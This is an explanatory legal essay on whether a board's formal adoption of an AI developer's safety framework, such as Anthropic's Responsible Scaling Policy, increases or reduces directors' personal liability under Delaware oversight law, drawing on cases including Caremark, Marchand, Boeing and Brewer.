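# Whether formal board adoption of an AI safety policy raises or lowers director liability

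## How directors can be held personally liable

A safety framework is an AI developer's written policy for assessing and limiting severe risks from its most capable models. Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's is the Frontier Safety Framework. A typical framework lists capabilities that would make a model dangerous, such as giving real help to someone building a biological weapon. It also describes the company's tests for those capabilities and the safeguards the company commits to applying if it finds them. Developers revise these documents fairly often. A loosening is a revision that removes or weakens a commitment.

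Either the board or executives can hold the power to approve and change the policy. Under board adoption, the directors vote to adopt the policy and reserve the power to change it, so loosening it requires another vote. Under a briefing arrangement, executives write and amend the policy and report on it to the directors at intervals. A company can also give the board no regular role, in which case directors hear about the policy when someone happens to raise it or when something has gone wrong.

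Formally adopting an AI safety policy may expose directors to personal liability, because it gives a court a standard to hold them to and a record of what they knew. It may also protect them, because it shows effort and lets them change the policy by a reasoned decision that a court will respect. Both arguments rest on a fairly small body of corporate law, most of it from Delaware.

American courts judge a director's duties under the law of the state that chartered the company, wherever its offices are. At the end of 2025, OpenAI's for-profit company and Anthropic were both Delaware public benefit corporations, which are for-profit companies whose directors must balance stockholders' returns against a stated public benefit and the interests of the people the company affects. Google's parent, Alphabet, and Meta were ordinary Delaware corporations. Microsoft was a Washington company and xAI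 a Nevada one, so courts would judge their directors' duties under those states' laws. Companies sometimes move their charters to another state.

### Care, loyalty and the exculpation clause

Directors owe the corporation and its stockholders a duty of care and a duty of loyalty. H2O's *Fiduciary Duties of Directors*, a chapter in an open-access law casebook, describes the duty of care as using the care that a reasonably prudent person in a similar position would think appropriate. The duty of loyalty requires a director to act in good faith and to reasonably believe that the act serves the company and its stockholders. The textbook breach of loyalty is self-dealing, as when a director sells the company his own building for twice its value. A director can breach the duty of care by approving a merger or a safety framework without having read the papers.

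Directors of most Delaware companies pay no damages for carelessness of that kind. Section 102(b)(7) of Delaware's *General Corporation Law* lets a corporation include a charter clause that removes or limits directors' personal liability to the company and its stockholders for money damages. Lawyers call this exculpation. The clause cannot cover breaches of loyalty, acts not in good faith, intentional misconduct, knowing violations of law, unlawful dividends and share repurchases, or deals from which a director drew an improper personal benefit, so in substance it covers only breaches of the duty of care. The protection is optional, but Vick's *Cooking Caremark* describes director exculpation as "ubiquitous" now that the statute has allowed it for more than 35 years.

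The exculpation clause protects directors only from money damages, so a court can still order a board to do something or stop doing it. It також covers only claims by the company and its stockholders, so it is no defence against a regulator or an injured member of the public. Since August 2022 a charter may exculpate certain senior officers too, but never in a suit brought on the company's behalf. A chief executive who also sits on the board therefore has the clause's full protection only for what she does as a director.

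Without care claims, a stockholder seeking damages from a director must show disloyalty, which in a case without self-dealing means showing bad faith. In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), the Delaware Supreme Court repeated three examples of bad faith from an earlier case about the Walt Disney Company: a director acts for some purpose other than the company's best interests, intends to break positive law (binding statutes and regulations), or knows he has a duty to act and deliberately does nothing.

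All three involve a state of mind, and the court said explicitly that bad faith is different in kind from gross negligence and more culpable. Gross negligence is already a demanding standard in this field. In the Delaware Court of Chancery, the state's trial court for corporate disputes, Vice Chancellor Zurn described it as conduct akin to recklessness, and said it was still not enough to make a director liable for failed oversight (*In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*, 2026). That case arose from a door panel that blew off a Boeing jet in January 2024. So a director who skims a long safety framework on the way to the meeting and votes for it may have breached the duty of care, but will owe no damages if the charter has the usual clause. A director who learns that the company skipped a test required by statute, and keeps quiet to protect a launch date, faces a real risk of personal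 liability.

### The business judgment rule

Courts also defer to boards, which protects directors whether or not the charter has an exculpation clause. In the Trados case of 2013, which H2O reprints, the Court of Chancery distinguished the standard of conduct, which is what directors ought to do, from the standard of review, which is the test a court applies when someone sues them. The standard of review is always more forgiving. It is ordinarily the business judgment rule, a presumption that the directors informed themselves before deciding, acted in good faith, and honestly believed that the decision served the company.

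A plaintiff can challenge any of those elements. If the plaintiff disproves none of them, the court asks only whether the decision was rational, meaning one logical way to pursue the company's aims. The rule also assumes that most of the directors who decided were independent and had no personal stake in the outcome. If actual conflicts leave the board without such a majority, the court applies its strictest standard, entire fairness, and the directors must prove that both the process and the price were fair.

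Chancellor Allen wrote in the Delaware Court of Chancery's *In re Caremark International Inc. Derivative Litigation* (1996) that this deference protects directors even when a judge or jury thinks their decision wrong, stupid or egregious, as long as they followed a rational process or made a good-faith effort to advance the company's interests. He reasoned that investors who hold many stocks can tolerate risk-taking by each company, and that directors who had to pay personally for bad outcomes would choose overly cautious projects. This reasoning is easier to accept when stockholders bear most of the loss than when an accident could hurt many outsiders, but courts apply the same rule in both cases.

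The business judgment rule applies only when directors have made a decision. H2O's teaching note *Stone v. Ritter* quotes the Delaware Supreme Court's 1984 ruling in *Aronson v. Lewis* that the rule has no role where directors have abdicated their functions or failed to act without consciously deciding to. A deliberate decision to leave things as they are can still qualify, so the rule's presumption can apply to a board that votes on a safety framework or considers a change and rejects it. If a board never took up the subject, the presumption does not apply, and a stockholder who wants to hold the board responsible will bring an oversight claim.

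### Oversight claims

An oversight claim accuses directors of failing, in bad faith, to set up or pay attention to a system for monitoring the company. For a long time, such claims posed little risk to Delaware directors. In Graham v. Allis-Chalmers (1963), a case about price-fixing by employees, the state's Supreme Court held that directors with no cause for suspicion need not run a "corporate system of espionage" to uncover wrongdoing.

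The modern law comes from the *Caremark* case. Caremark, a health-care company, had paid doctors who sent it patients, and federal law forbids payments that induce referrals of Medicare and Medicaid patients. The company pleaded guilty to one felony and paid out about $250 million, which its stockholders sued the directors to recover. The parties settled, and the Delaware Court of Chancery had to decide whether the settlement was fair. Chancellor William Allen read the earlier *Graham* decision narrowly. Directors may trust their employees, he wrote, but they must also try in good faith to make sure that the company has an information and reporting system they judge adequate, though its level of detail is a matter of business judgment. Only a "sustained or systematic failure" of oversight would show the lack of good faith that liability requires, and he called the theory possibly the hardest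 in corporation law on which to win. He approved the settlement, which consisted of compliance reforms, the plaintiffs having dropped their request for money from the directors during negotiations.

Allen had treated oversight as part of the duty of care. Ten years later, in *Stone v. Ritter*, the Delaware Supreme Court endorsed his test but made oversight part of the duty of loyalty, reasoning that a director cannot be loyal without acting in good faith. The change made clear that a plaintiff had to prove bad faith, but it also meant that the exculpation clause would not protect directors from a plaintiff who did.

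*Stone* shows how hard it is to prove that directors acted in bad faith. Employees of AmSouth, a bank, had opened accounts for two men running a Ponzi scheme and failed to file the suspicious-activity reports that federal law required. The bank paid $50 million in fines and penalties, and a federal regulator concluded that its anti-money-laundering programme lacked adequate oversight by the board and management. The stockholders conceded that the directors had received no warning signs but argued that the board had never put proper controls in place. They lost, so even an official finding of inadequate board oversight did not establish bad faith.

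*Stone* also set out the two forms an oversight claim can take. In the no-system form, the directors "utterly failed to implement any reporting or information system or controls". In the ignored-warning form, they set up a system but consciously failed to monitor it, so they did not learn of problems needing their attention. Both forms require bad faith. In the 2026 Boeing opinion, the Delaware Court of Chancery described a more extreme variant on the same spectrum, in which directors knowingly have the company break the law because it is profitable.

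Two refinements of the doctrine matter for AI developers. Since Marchand v. Barnhill (2019), a case about contaminated ice cream, courts have paid closer attention to "mission-critical" risks, which are so central to the business that the board itself must monitor them. Courts also apply the doctrine mainly to the risk of breaking the law, and seldom if ever to the risk that a lawful business plan turns out badly.

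A board with no regular part in the safety policy is more exposed than other boards to a claim that it had no oversight system. But the policy is only one of several elements of oversight, and a board that hears about model safety through an audit or risk committee has a reporting system even if it has never seen the policy. A claim that directors ignored a warning requires that they received one, and boards that have adopted the policy or are briefed on it will receive more warnings.

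### What counts as a red flag

Courts use "red flag" far more narrowly than managers do, to mean a warning so clear that ignoring it implies a director consciously disregarded a duty. The Delaware Court of Chancery applied three tests in the 2026 Boeing case, and an alleged warning has to pass all of them to count as a red flag.

A red flag counts only if it reached the directors. An alarming email between two engineers does not count if the board never saw it. A vague mention is not enough either. The Boeing plaintiffs cited reports telling directors that the aviation regulator had opened compliance actions, but did not allege that the directors knew what those actions were about. If bad news could not reach the directors because they had never set up a channel for it, however, the plaintiff can try the no-system claim instead.

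The warning must also have made clear to the board that the company was violating the law or heading for what judges call a corporate trauma. Past traumas have usually involved deaths or damage to people's health. Regular reports on known risks that include management's plans for dealing with them generally fail this test. Zurn called such reports "yellow flags" and worried that treating every report as a warning would turn thorough reporting into evidence of disloyalty.

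Finally, the warning has to concern the kind of misconduct that later caused the harm. *2024 Caremark Developments* (Weinstein, Richter and colleagues, 2024) describes a suit against the directors of Walgreens, a pharmacy chain whose software dispensed more insulin pens than doctors had prescribed. The plaintiffs pointed to legal violations elsewhere in the company, but the court said that knowing of illegality in one part of a large business does not put directors on notice of a separate problem in another. By the same logic, a report that a developer was mishandling users' personal data would not be a red flag for a later failure of its safeguards against biological weapons.

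Directors have a duty to respond to a red flag, but courts judge the response leniently. The Walgreens audit committee met six times between April and October 2017 to hear about the government's investigation, and the company fixed the software in April 2018. It later paid $209.2 million to settle. The plaintiffs complained that the board had done too little, too late, but the court held that this complaint was incompatible with bad faith.

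Doing nothing is riskier, especially when the problem is large. One suit concerned executives' private use of corporate jets at Skechers, a shoe company. A board committee had asked management to draft a policy but never received one. The court saw no bad faith, because the problem was small and contained. But Weinstein and colleagues report that the court added that some risks are so large that inaction alone can support an inference of bad faith. Safety frameworks exist for risks of that size, so this remark matters more to an AI developer's directors than the outcome does.

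### The derivative suit and the demand requirement

Almost every case described so far is a derivative suit, which a stockholder brings on the company's behalf. If directors' misconduct costs a company a billion dollars in fines, the company is the injured party and receives any damages. The claim belongs to the company, and by statute the board manages the company's affairs, so the board normally decides whether the company should sue the board's own members.

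A stockholder can pursue the company's claim against its directors in two ways. She can demand that the board sue, and go to court herself if it wrongfully refuses. Or she can sue without making a demand and show that it would have been futile because the directors could not judge it impartially. Plaintiffs nearly always argue futility, since in Delaware a stockholder who makes a demand concedes that the board was fit to consider it. To show futility, her complaint must give particular facts under Court of Chancery Rule 23.1, rather than the general allegations that can begin an ordinary lawsuit.

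The current test comes from the Delaware Supreme Court's *United Food and Commercial Workers Union v. Zuckerberg* (2021), a suit against Facebook's directors. The court asks whether each director received a material personal benefit from the alleged misconduct, faces a substantial likelihood of liability for it, or lacks independence from someone who meets either of those conditions. If at least half the directors meet any of the three conditions, the suit can go ahead. The court applies the test separately to each claim and considers the board in office when the stockholder filed suit.

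In oversight cases, the argument is usually about whether directors face a substantial likelihood of liability, and the exculpation clause matters here too. The law firm Holland & Knight (2021) summarised the *Zuckerberg* ruling as meaning that, where the charter has the clause, a care claim creates no substantial likelihood of liability and so does not excuse demand. If a developer with this clause has nine directors, two of whom joined after the events in question, a stockholder who relies on likely liability has to allege, with particulars, that at least five of the other seven acted in bad faith, because evidence that they were careless would not be enough, even if it covered all seven.

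She has to do this before discovery, the stage at which a plaintiff can compel the other side to hand over documents and answer questions under oath. Her main source is section 220 of the Delaware statute, which lets stockholders inspect certain corporate books and records, chiefly board minutes and the papers given to directors. The Boeing plaintiffs used it and filled ninety-five pages of their complaint with what the board had read. Minutes can supply the facts a plaintiff needs, but the judge can then check the complaint against them, as the Boeing judge could, and can dismiss it if it quotes them selectively.

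For these reasons, courts decide most oversight cases on the complaint, and the directors usually win. Weinstein and colleagues write that the Court of Chancery historically dismissed such claims almost every time, but that a few have survived in recent years, generally where the facts were egregious and a disaster had killed people or harmed their health. Four rulings between October 2023 and February 2024 again stressed the high bar for these claims. However, the Delaware Supreme Court revived a suit against the directors of AmerisourceBergen, a drug distributor, over its part in the opioid crisis, even though a federal court had found after a trial that the company complied with the law. The Boeing dismissal of August 2026 fits the historical pattern of dismissals.

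This procedural history limits what a director can learn from the cases. At the pleading stage, a judge takes well-pleaded facts as true and draws reasonable inferences for the plaintiff, so a complaint can survive without any of its allegations being proved. Directors then face discovery, legal costs, months of demands on their attention and strong pressure to settle. For a director weighing board adoption, the main question is therefore whether it would make a complaint easier or harder to dismiss, since a judgment for damages after trial is much less likely.

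### AI in the Delaware courts

No court had tested these rules on an AI developer's safety policy by the middle of 2026. Coleman, King and Janvier, litigators at the law firm Akerman, wrote in *Operational AI Washing* (June 2026) that no final Delaware decision had yet applied *Caremark* to a failure of AI governance. They expect courts to apply the existing principles unchanged when such claims arrive. Their prediction is reasonable, since courts have already extended the doctrine from banking to ice cream to aircraft without changing it much.

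Pierluigi Matera, a law professor, reached a similar view in *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, published on the CLS Blue Sky Blog. He argues that the legal standard is still bad faith, but that AI changes how directors prove their good faith. His main concern is companies that use AI to monitor themselves, where a faulty model may keep a warning from reaching the board. Directors cannot consciously disregard a warning that never appeared, but they can disregard signs that the monitoring has stopped working, such as a sudden fall in alerts or a regulator's inquiry into something the system missed. A developer whose framework relies on automated tests of its own models has the same weakness, and its directors would do well to ask how they would find out if the tests had failed.

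## The case that adopting the policy raises liability

The argument that board adoption raises liability is that it creates a record of what directors knew and failed to act on. A safety framework sets a standard for the company and requires staff to report departures from it to the board. A director who learns from such a report that a safety test has failed must respond. The reports and the board's minutes show what the directors knew and when. If they do nothing and a disaster follows, a stockholder can allege that they deliberately ignored a known duty to act. *Stone v. Ritter* includes this among its examples of bad faith, and no exculpation clause covers it.

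Suppose a board approves a framework that requires the company to test every new model, before release, for its ability to help build a biological weapon. A team skips half of the tests to meet a launch date, an employee reports it, and an internal investigation confirms the report. The directors read the finding in the papers for their next meeting and move on to the next item. If someone later uses that model in an attack, a stockholder can point to a rule the directors approved, a confirmed breach of it, and the date they learned of the breach. If the board had played no part in the policy, the stockholder might be unable to show that any director knew about the tests.

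### Reports to the board under Anthropic's policy

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) contains most of what this argument relies on. Version 3.4 took effect on July 8, 2026. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of carrying out the policy, propose changes. The board approves them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees choose some of the company's directors. Anthropic has required board approval since the first version, in September 2023, and kept the requirement when it rewrote the policy in February 2026.

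The governance section also sets out how directors learn of a breach. Staff can report possible noncompliance anonymously or under their own names. The company must investigate promptly, correct any problem it confirms, and document both the report and its findings. It updates the board on these reports every quarter, "whether substantiated or not". If it confirms a report that involves a material safety risk, it must notify the board promptly. Staff can also take complaints about the Responsible Scaling Officer's conduct straight to a director, because at least one person who receives them must sit on the board.

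A prompt notice would be unusually good evidence for a plaintiff. According to Weinstein, Richter and colleagues in *Caremark Claim Survives Board's Delay in Ending Illegal Practices*, Delaware judges have often refused to treat a whistleblower's complaint, a lawsuit or a subpoena as a red flag, because none of them shows that the company did anything wrong. But by the time Anthropic's directors receive a prompt notice, the company has looked into the complaint and concluded that it is true and serious, so they could not plausibly say they took it for an unhappy employee's grievance.

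The quarterly updates are weaker evidence. They include complaints that came to nothing. A list of open items with management's response to each also resembles the routine reporting that the judge in the 2026 Boeing case called "yellow flags". But a court can consider several weak warnings together, as the Court of Chancery did in a 2025 case about a bank's overdraft fees. Directors would find it harder to explain away a complaint that recurs in four consecutive updates than one that appears once.

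Both kinds of report go to the whole board, so every director then in office learns the same information. This helps a plaintiff who must show likely liability for at least half the directors. If a report went only to a three-member committee, she would need other evidence that the rest of a nine-member board knew.

About once a year, Anthropic also commissions an outside reviewer to check whether it followed the policy's main procedural commitments, but not whether its safeguards were good enough. This focus on procedure can help a plaintiff, because directors can defend almost any judgment about a safeguard's quality, while whether a required step was taken is a question of fact. The policy does not say who receives the review. If only management sees the results, they are not evidence of what the directors knew, though a board that knew about the review and never asked to see it would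 have trouble explaining why.

Directors also receive the company's Risk Reports, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months to explain how dangerous it thinks its models are. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve each report, then share it with the board along with internal feedback on it. The company asks for that feedback to find weaknesses in the method and gaps in the evidence, so directors may have written criticism by staff of the analysis behind a release. The board must also approve the report if the company's case for going ahead depends heavily on marginal risk, meaning that its models add little to a danger that other developers' models already pose. The business judgment rule would ordinarily protect that vote, but the directors could not later claim they were never told that the overall danger was high.

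Executives could be responsible for a policy that contained all of these reporting duties. A board vote adds the directors' own agreement that the subject is important. Directors who have adopted a policy on "the catastrophic risks we prioritize most" would find it hard to deny that these risks are mission-critical or to claim that they didn't know the company's rule.

Many of the policy's statements would be difficult to breach. Anthropic calls the whole document voluntary and describes the goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a published plan for improving its safeguards, as "not hard commitments". The governance provisions are firmer because it is easy to establish whether the company sent the quarterly update. A plaintiff would therefore find procedural lapses easiest to prove. But a late update to the board is seldom the misconduct that causes the harm, so it would rarely count as a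 red flag.

### How stockholders obtain board papers

These documents help a plaintiff only if she can get them before discovery, usually through section 220. A stockholder sends the company a sworn written demand stating a proper purpose for inspecting its records. Investigating possible wrongdoing is a proper purpose if she has a credible basis for suspecting it, which is far less than proof. If the company refuses or does not answer within five business days, she can ask the Court of Chancery to order the inspection.

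Until 2025 the statute did not define "books and records", and judges sometimes ordered companies to hand over emails and management's working files when the formal board papers left gaps. Delaware's legislature narrowed the right in March 2025 by listing what the term covers. The list includes minutes of board and committee meetings, records of any board or committee action, and materials that directors received in connection with those actions. It also includes the charter and bylaws, recent financial statements, and directors' and officers' independence questionnaires.

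Emails and management's internal reports are not on the list. To get them, a stockholder must now show a compelling need and prove by clear and convincing evidence that the specific records are necessary. Her demand must also describe her purpose and the records she wants with "reasonable particularity". Weinstein and colleagues think the changes may make oversight claims harder to bring, since plaintiffs have typically based those claims on section 220 documents.

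Formal adoption opens more of a company's safety record to inspection by stockholders. A vote to adopt or amend the policy is a board action, so a stockholder can ask for the draft, the slides and any memo the directors received before voting, apart from privileged legal advice. If executives control the policy and only brief the board on it, she can still inspect the minutes of the briefing, but the company can argue that she has no right to the slides because the board took no action. If the board must approve every change, each revision adds another set of papers she can ask for, including management's reasons for any loosening of the policy.

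The papers behind a quarterly update are harder to classify. If the directors hear the update and take no action, the company can argue that the papers fall outside the list. If they order a fix, the report that prompted the fix counts as a document they received in connection with an action. Boards that respond to warnings may therefore have to disclose more than boards that do not. Even without the papers, a stockholder suing a passive board would still have minutes showing that the directors received an update and did nothing.

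Publishing the policy makes a shareholder's demand for board records easier to write. Anthropic's policy calls for four board updates a year and prompt notice of any serious confirmed breach, so a shareholder who has read it can ask for the minutes that deal with them. A company gains little by keeping thin records. If it has no minutes, the court can order it to produce whatever served the same purpose, and a judge may draw conclusions from what existing minutes leave out.

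### Cases in which directors knew of a warning

In *Teamsters Local 443 Health Services & Insurance Plan v. Chou* (2020), Vice Chancellor Glasscock counted missing minutes against the directors. The case concerned a business within AmerisourceBergen that sold syringes filled with cancer drugs. Manufacturers put slightly more than one dose in each vial to allow for error, and the business pooled the surplus in unsterile conditions to make extra doses. According to the plaintiffs, its records showed more than 32,000 syringes containing foreign matter between 2007 and 2013. An AmerisourceBergen subsidiary later pleaded guilty to a federal offence and paid $260 million, and it agreed to pay another $625 million to settle civil claims.

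The plaintiffs cited four warnings, and Glasscock examined what the directors knew about each. Michael Mullen, a former chief operating officer of the division, had filed a whistleblower suit about the surplus drug. Glasscock inferred that the directors knew what Mullen alleged because they had signed annual reports that disclosed the suit. He drew the same inference about a federal subpoena. The press had reported a Food and Drug Administration search of the premises, but the plaintiffs had not shown that the board knew of it, so he did not draw the inference there. The fourth warning was a 2006 request for money to expand the site, which the board approved without discussing compliance. Glasscock rejected it because failing to ask questions is different from ignoring a warning.

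The remaining warning was a law firm's assessment of the company's compliance programme. In 2008 the audit committee heard that the division was poorly integrated into it. Glasscock did not decide whether this would have been enough on its own, but he treated the later warnings as more serious because of it. An outside review of a safety framework could have the same effect if it reached the directors and they did not follow it up.

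AmerisourceBergen's directors argued that they had responded. The company produced minutes that were almost entirely blacked out, except for a few lines showing that directors had received updates on legal matters. It had also hired a second law firm to review the business. Glasscock saw evidence of a review but not of a "tangible reaction". Because the company had certified that it had produced everything the section 220 order required, the plaintiffs were entitled to the inference that an event not in the minutes had not happened. The subpoena did not appear in the minutes, so Glasscock inferred that the board had never discussed it.

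Board adoption would give plaintiffs more opportunities to draw inferences from gaps in the minutes, because an adopted policy sets expectations about what the minutes should contain. If a policy requires quarterly updates and the minutes record none for six months, a plaintiff can argue that the updates stopped and that no director noticed.

The warnings in *Chou* concerned breaches of drug-safety law. The board appointed a new independent director as a committee of one, and he concluded that the company should not pursue the claim against the directors. The Court of Chancery accepted his conclusion in 2023 and dismissed the case before trial.

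AmerisourceBergen's directors were also the defendants in *Lebanon County Employees' Retirement Fund v. Collis*, the opioid suit that the Delaware Supreme Court revived in December 2023. Here too the warnings concerned breaches of law. According to Hogan Lovells' *Lebanon County v. Collis*, the plaintiffs alleged that the directors had failed to oversee compliance with opioid distribution laws and had pursued profits from opioid sales without paying for adequate controls. According to Reynolds (2023), *Delaware High Court Gives Investors Another Shot*, the trial judge thought these allegations were strong enough on their own, and the Supreme Court agreed.

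The trial judge had dismissed the case anyway because the federal court had found the company in compliance. According to Justia's *Delaware Supreme Court Opinion Summaries*, the Supreme Court held that he should not have used that finding, partly because using it changed the date at which a court assesses whether a demand would have been futile. A director who ignores a warning therefore cannot count on a later ruling in the company's favour to end the suit.

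The complaint in *Collis* drew on thousands of pages of internal company documents, according to *Delaware Supreme Court Revives Derivative Claims* by KTMC, a law firm that represents stockholders. A stockholder who relied on section 220 alone would now struggle to gather as many. She would depend more on what the board itself had received, so a board's decision to receive more material matters more than it did before 2025.

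*Brewer v. Turner* (2025) shows that not every response to a warning protects directors. In November 2019 the board of Regions Financial, which owns a bank, received a draft complaint from Jeffrey Lee, its former deputy general counsel. Lee wrote that the company had fired him for questioning its overdraft fees, and he explained in detail how the fees broke federal rules. Regions settled with him within two weeks. The directors discussed the complaint, hired a law firm to investigate, and assigned an internal working group to review overdraft fees. The federal consumer-finance regulator opened its own inquiry in September 2020, and Regions ended the practices in July 2021. It later paid $191 million, including a $50 million penalty.

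Chancellor McCormick let the claim go ahead. Lee and the regulator had both said that the company delayed ending the practices until it had a plan to replace the revenue. She found this reasonably conceivable, which is all a complaint has to establish. She wrote that consciously delaying the end of conduct the board knows is illegal supports an inference of bad faith. The law firm's work did not rebut the inference, because the company had redacted most of the minutes and nobody could tell what the lawyers had recommended.

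Weinstein and colleagues consider this a fairly broad reading of the doctrine, since courts had usually let boards decide when to respond. They think the decisive fact was that the directors may have deliberately continued an illegal practice for the money. According to the ABA Banking Journal, McCormick let the claim proceed against nine directors and dismissed those who had left before Lee's complaint or joined after the practices ended. A dated record of who received each warning would let a court sort an AI developer's directors the same way.

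Lee's warning, like those in the two AmerisourceBergen cases, was about breaking the law. In *Chou*, Glasscock tied the need for more rigorous oversight to "externally imposed regulations", but a company writes its own policy. An employee's report under a safety framework will usually be about a breach of the framework. Unless a statute such as California's SB 53 makes the same conduct unlawful, a plaintiff would have to persuade a court to treat the breach of a voluntary policy as seriously as a breach of law, which none of these three rulings directly supports.

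*Garfield v. Allen* (2022) comes closer. A company granted share awards that exceeded a limit in its stockholder-approved pay plan, and the board left the awards in place after a stockholder's letter pointed out the problem. Weinstein and colleagues report that the court was uneasy about letting plaintiffs create red flags by writing letters. But it held that the source of a warning does not matter if directors knew of a serious problem and consciously ignored it. Employees or stockholders could write similar letters about a safety framework. The case is only a partial precedent, though, because directors can change a safety framework themselves but cannot waive a limit that stockholders approved.

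### The suit against Alphabet's directors

Plaintiffs have begun to cite ignored warnings in lawsuits against the boards of AI developers. On November 11, 2026, stockholder Phil Rosen sued 13 directors and officers of Alphabet in a federal court in California. According to Rijo (2026), in *Alphabet investor sues Pichai and 12 others over Google's AI training data*, Rosen alleges that Alphabet's leaders let Google train its models on pirated books, copied images and music, and recordings of people's voices, while telling investors that this was "responsible AI". He wants damages for the company, the return of executives' pay, and changes to how the board oversees compliance. Alphabet had not responded by the end of November, and no court had ruled on the allegations.

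Rosen's evidence that the directors knew is largely other people's lawsuits. Bot Mutiny's *Alphabet Shareholder Sues Pichai, Page, Brin and Board Over AI Training* (2026) reports that he lists copyright cases against Google going back to July 2023, and an earlier biometric data case that he says Google settled for $100 million. He also cites settlements by other AI developers. According to Law360's *Alphabet Board Accused Of Ignoring 'Blazing Red' AI Flags*, he accuses the board of ignoring red flags that the company was misleading the public and training its models unlawfully, conduct that he says led to a costly "tidal wave of litigation". The laws allegedly broken are copyright law and an Illinois statute on biometric privacy. Rosen does not rely on a breach of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework or any other internal rule.

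The lawsuits Rosen relies on are only accusations. Courts are still working out when training on copyrighted material is lawful, and directors who believed it was lawful did not knowingly break the law. Rosen's allegations about the defendants also rest on "information and belief" from his lawyers' investigation. A plaintiff would have much stronger evidence of the directors' knowledge with a confirmed internal report and minutes showing that the board had read it.

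The Rosen complaint singles out the three members of the audit committee, arguing that they had "heightened responsibilities to identify, assess, and mitigate risks". The plaintiffs treat these directors' assigned responsibilities as a reason to hold them to a higher standard. A board that reserves control of the safety framework to itself would invite the same argument about every member.

Similar suits will probably follow, because lawyers can reuse the theory. Rosen and the same law firm had already sued Apple's directors, in Bottini and Wissbroecker's *Verified Stockholder Derivative Complaint* (2026). Law360's *Apple Hit With Derivative Suit Over AI Copyright Infringement* describes that case as about knowingly using copyrighted material to develop AI. The D&O Diary's *AI-Related IP Litigation Triggers Follow-On D&O Lawsuit* (April 2026) reported a similar suit against Adobe's board.

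Another suit against Alphabet's board relies on warnings that would be harder to dismiss as accusations. Bot Mutiny's *Oklahoma Law Enforcement Retirement System Sues Alphabet Directors* (2026) describes a pension fund's claim that the directors ignored years of government action over breaches of privacy law, including state cases about location tracking that helped cost the company more than $2 billion.

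### When the board acts on a report

The argument for higher liability is weakest at its last step, which requires that the board ignored a breach it knew about. A board that deals with the breach has not ignored it, and courts usually leave the details of the response to the directors, as the Walgreens case shows. Anthropic's reporting rules also make a response likely. The company must take corrective action on any report it substantiates, so a prompt notice should normally reach the board with a remedy already under way. The minutes that prove the directors knew about the breach would then also record their response.

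Directors are most tempted to delay a remedy when it is expensive. Suppose they learn that a popular model lacks a safeguard that the policy requires, and that engineers need three months to build it. Withdrawing the model would cost a great deal of revenue and help competitors, so the board keeps it on sale in the meantime. If the law requires the safeguard, *Brewer* is a close precedent for a claim. If only the company's policy requires it, selling the model is lawful, and the directors can defend the delay as a business decision. Their defense would be stronger if they had weighed the risk of those three months and recorded their reasons than if they had only noted the problem.

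Directors also have to be able to prove what they did. In both *Chou* and *Brewer* the board had hired lawyers, but the company withheld or redacted their advice as privileged, so the judge could not tell whether the board had followed it. Directors can reduce this problem by recording their actions separately from the legal advice behind them. Weinstein and colleagues recommend minutes showing that the board received the law firm's report, considered it and took specific steps in response.

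Corporate lawyers often tell clients that a written rule nobody follows is worse than no rule at all. For a safety framework, that advice favours a short policy made up of goals, or one that the board does not own. Weinstein and colleagues, who practise at a firm that advises companies, do not go that far. After *Brewer*, they tell boards to identify the company's central compliance risks, monitor them at board level and end illegal practices promptly. Where the law applies, directors would have those duties even without a policy. But the older advice can still help directors decide which commitments to adopt. If they expect the company to miss a commitment regularly, they would do better to reword or drop it before the vote than to receive a report of the failure every quarter.

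## The case that adopting the policy lowers liability

The argument that board adoption lowers liability also starts from the requirement of bad faith. Directors who adopt a safety policy, read the reports it requires and follow up on problems leave dated evidence that they were trying to do their job. Courts already presume that directors act in good faith. But after a disaster a stockholder will allege that the board wasn't paying attention, and if the board's papers contain nothing to contradict her, a judge may let the suit go ahead.

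Suppose again that a team skips half of the biological-weapons tests and an employee reports it. This time the directors postpone the launch, order the missing tests, and ask for the results at their next meeting. Months after the release, someone gets around the model's safeguards and uses the model in an attack. A stockholder who inspects the board's papers will find proof that the directors knew about a breach, but also a record of what they did about it. In the 2026 case, Boeing and its directors filed about 150 exhibits, many of them board papers, and won dismissal before discovery.

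Adopting a policy also helps directors defend against a claim that they had no reporting system. A policy that requires quarterly reports to directors is such a system, as long as the reports arrive and the directors read them.

### Boards with nothing in their minutes

Blue Bell Creameries made only ice cream, so few risks mattered more to its business than food safety. In 2015 a listeria outbreak traced to its products killed three people, and a stockholder sued the directors. Willkie's *Delaware Supreme Court Decision in Marchand Potentially Impacts Caremark Standard* (2019) reports that the board had no food safety committee, no regular time for discussing the subject, and no procedure for bringing problems to the directors. Managers had seen signs of possible contamination before the outbreak but never told the directors.

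According to JD Supra's summary, the trial court dismissed the suit because the complaint questioned how well Blue Bell's reporting system worked, not whether one existed. The Delaware Supreme Court reversed in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019). Blue Bell had nominally complied with federal food-safety rules, but that did not show its board was monitoring anything.

Because the minutes showed no regular discussion of food safety, the court inferred that there had been none, and then inferred a lack of good faith. According to Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019), the court held that a plaintiff can support that inference by showing that a board "has undertaken no efforts to make sure it is informed" about a compliance issue critical to the business. Managers had kept the bad news from the directors, but this did not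 help the directors because the plaintiff's complaint was that the board had set up no way to hear it.

An AI developer could be in Blue Bell's position even with excellent safety staff. Its researchers might test every model and write careful reports for the chief executive. But if the directors have no set time for discussing those reports and no rule about which problems must reach them, the quality of the staff's work is weak evidence of the board's oversight.

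Boeing's directors had the same gap when two 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Zurn (2021), in *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*, let the stockholders' suit proceed. Debevoise's *Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing Caremark Claims* (2026) attributes this to two findings: no board committee was responsible for airplane safety, and the board received no regular safety reports. Zurn inferred from the board's papers that the directors had not routinely discussed whether the planes were safe. The directors had also publicly claimed to have taken steps to monitor safety that they had not taken, which she saw as evidence that they knew they were falling short. She let the plaintiffs argue that the first crash was a red flag the board had ignored.

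A developer that publishes a policy promising regular board reviews and then skips them would give a plaintiff similar evidence. But neither ruling required a board to vote on a safety policy. Each board lacked a group of directors responsible for the subject, a timetable, and a way for bad news to reach them. A safety policy can supply all three, though a committee charter could too.

### Boeing's oversight after the settlement

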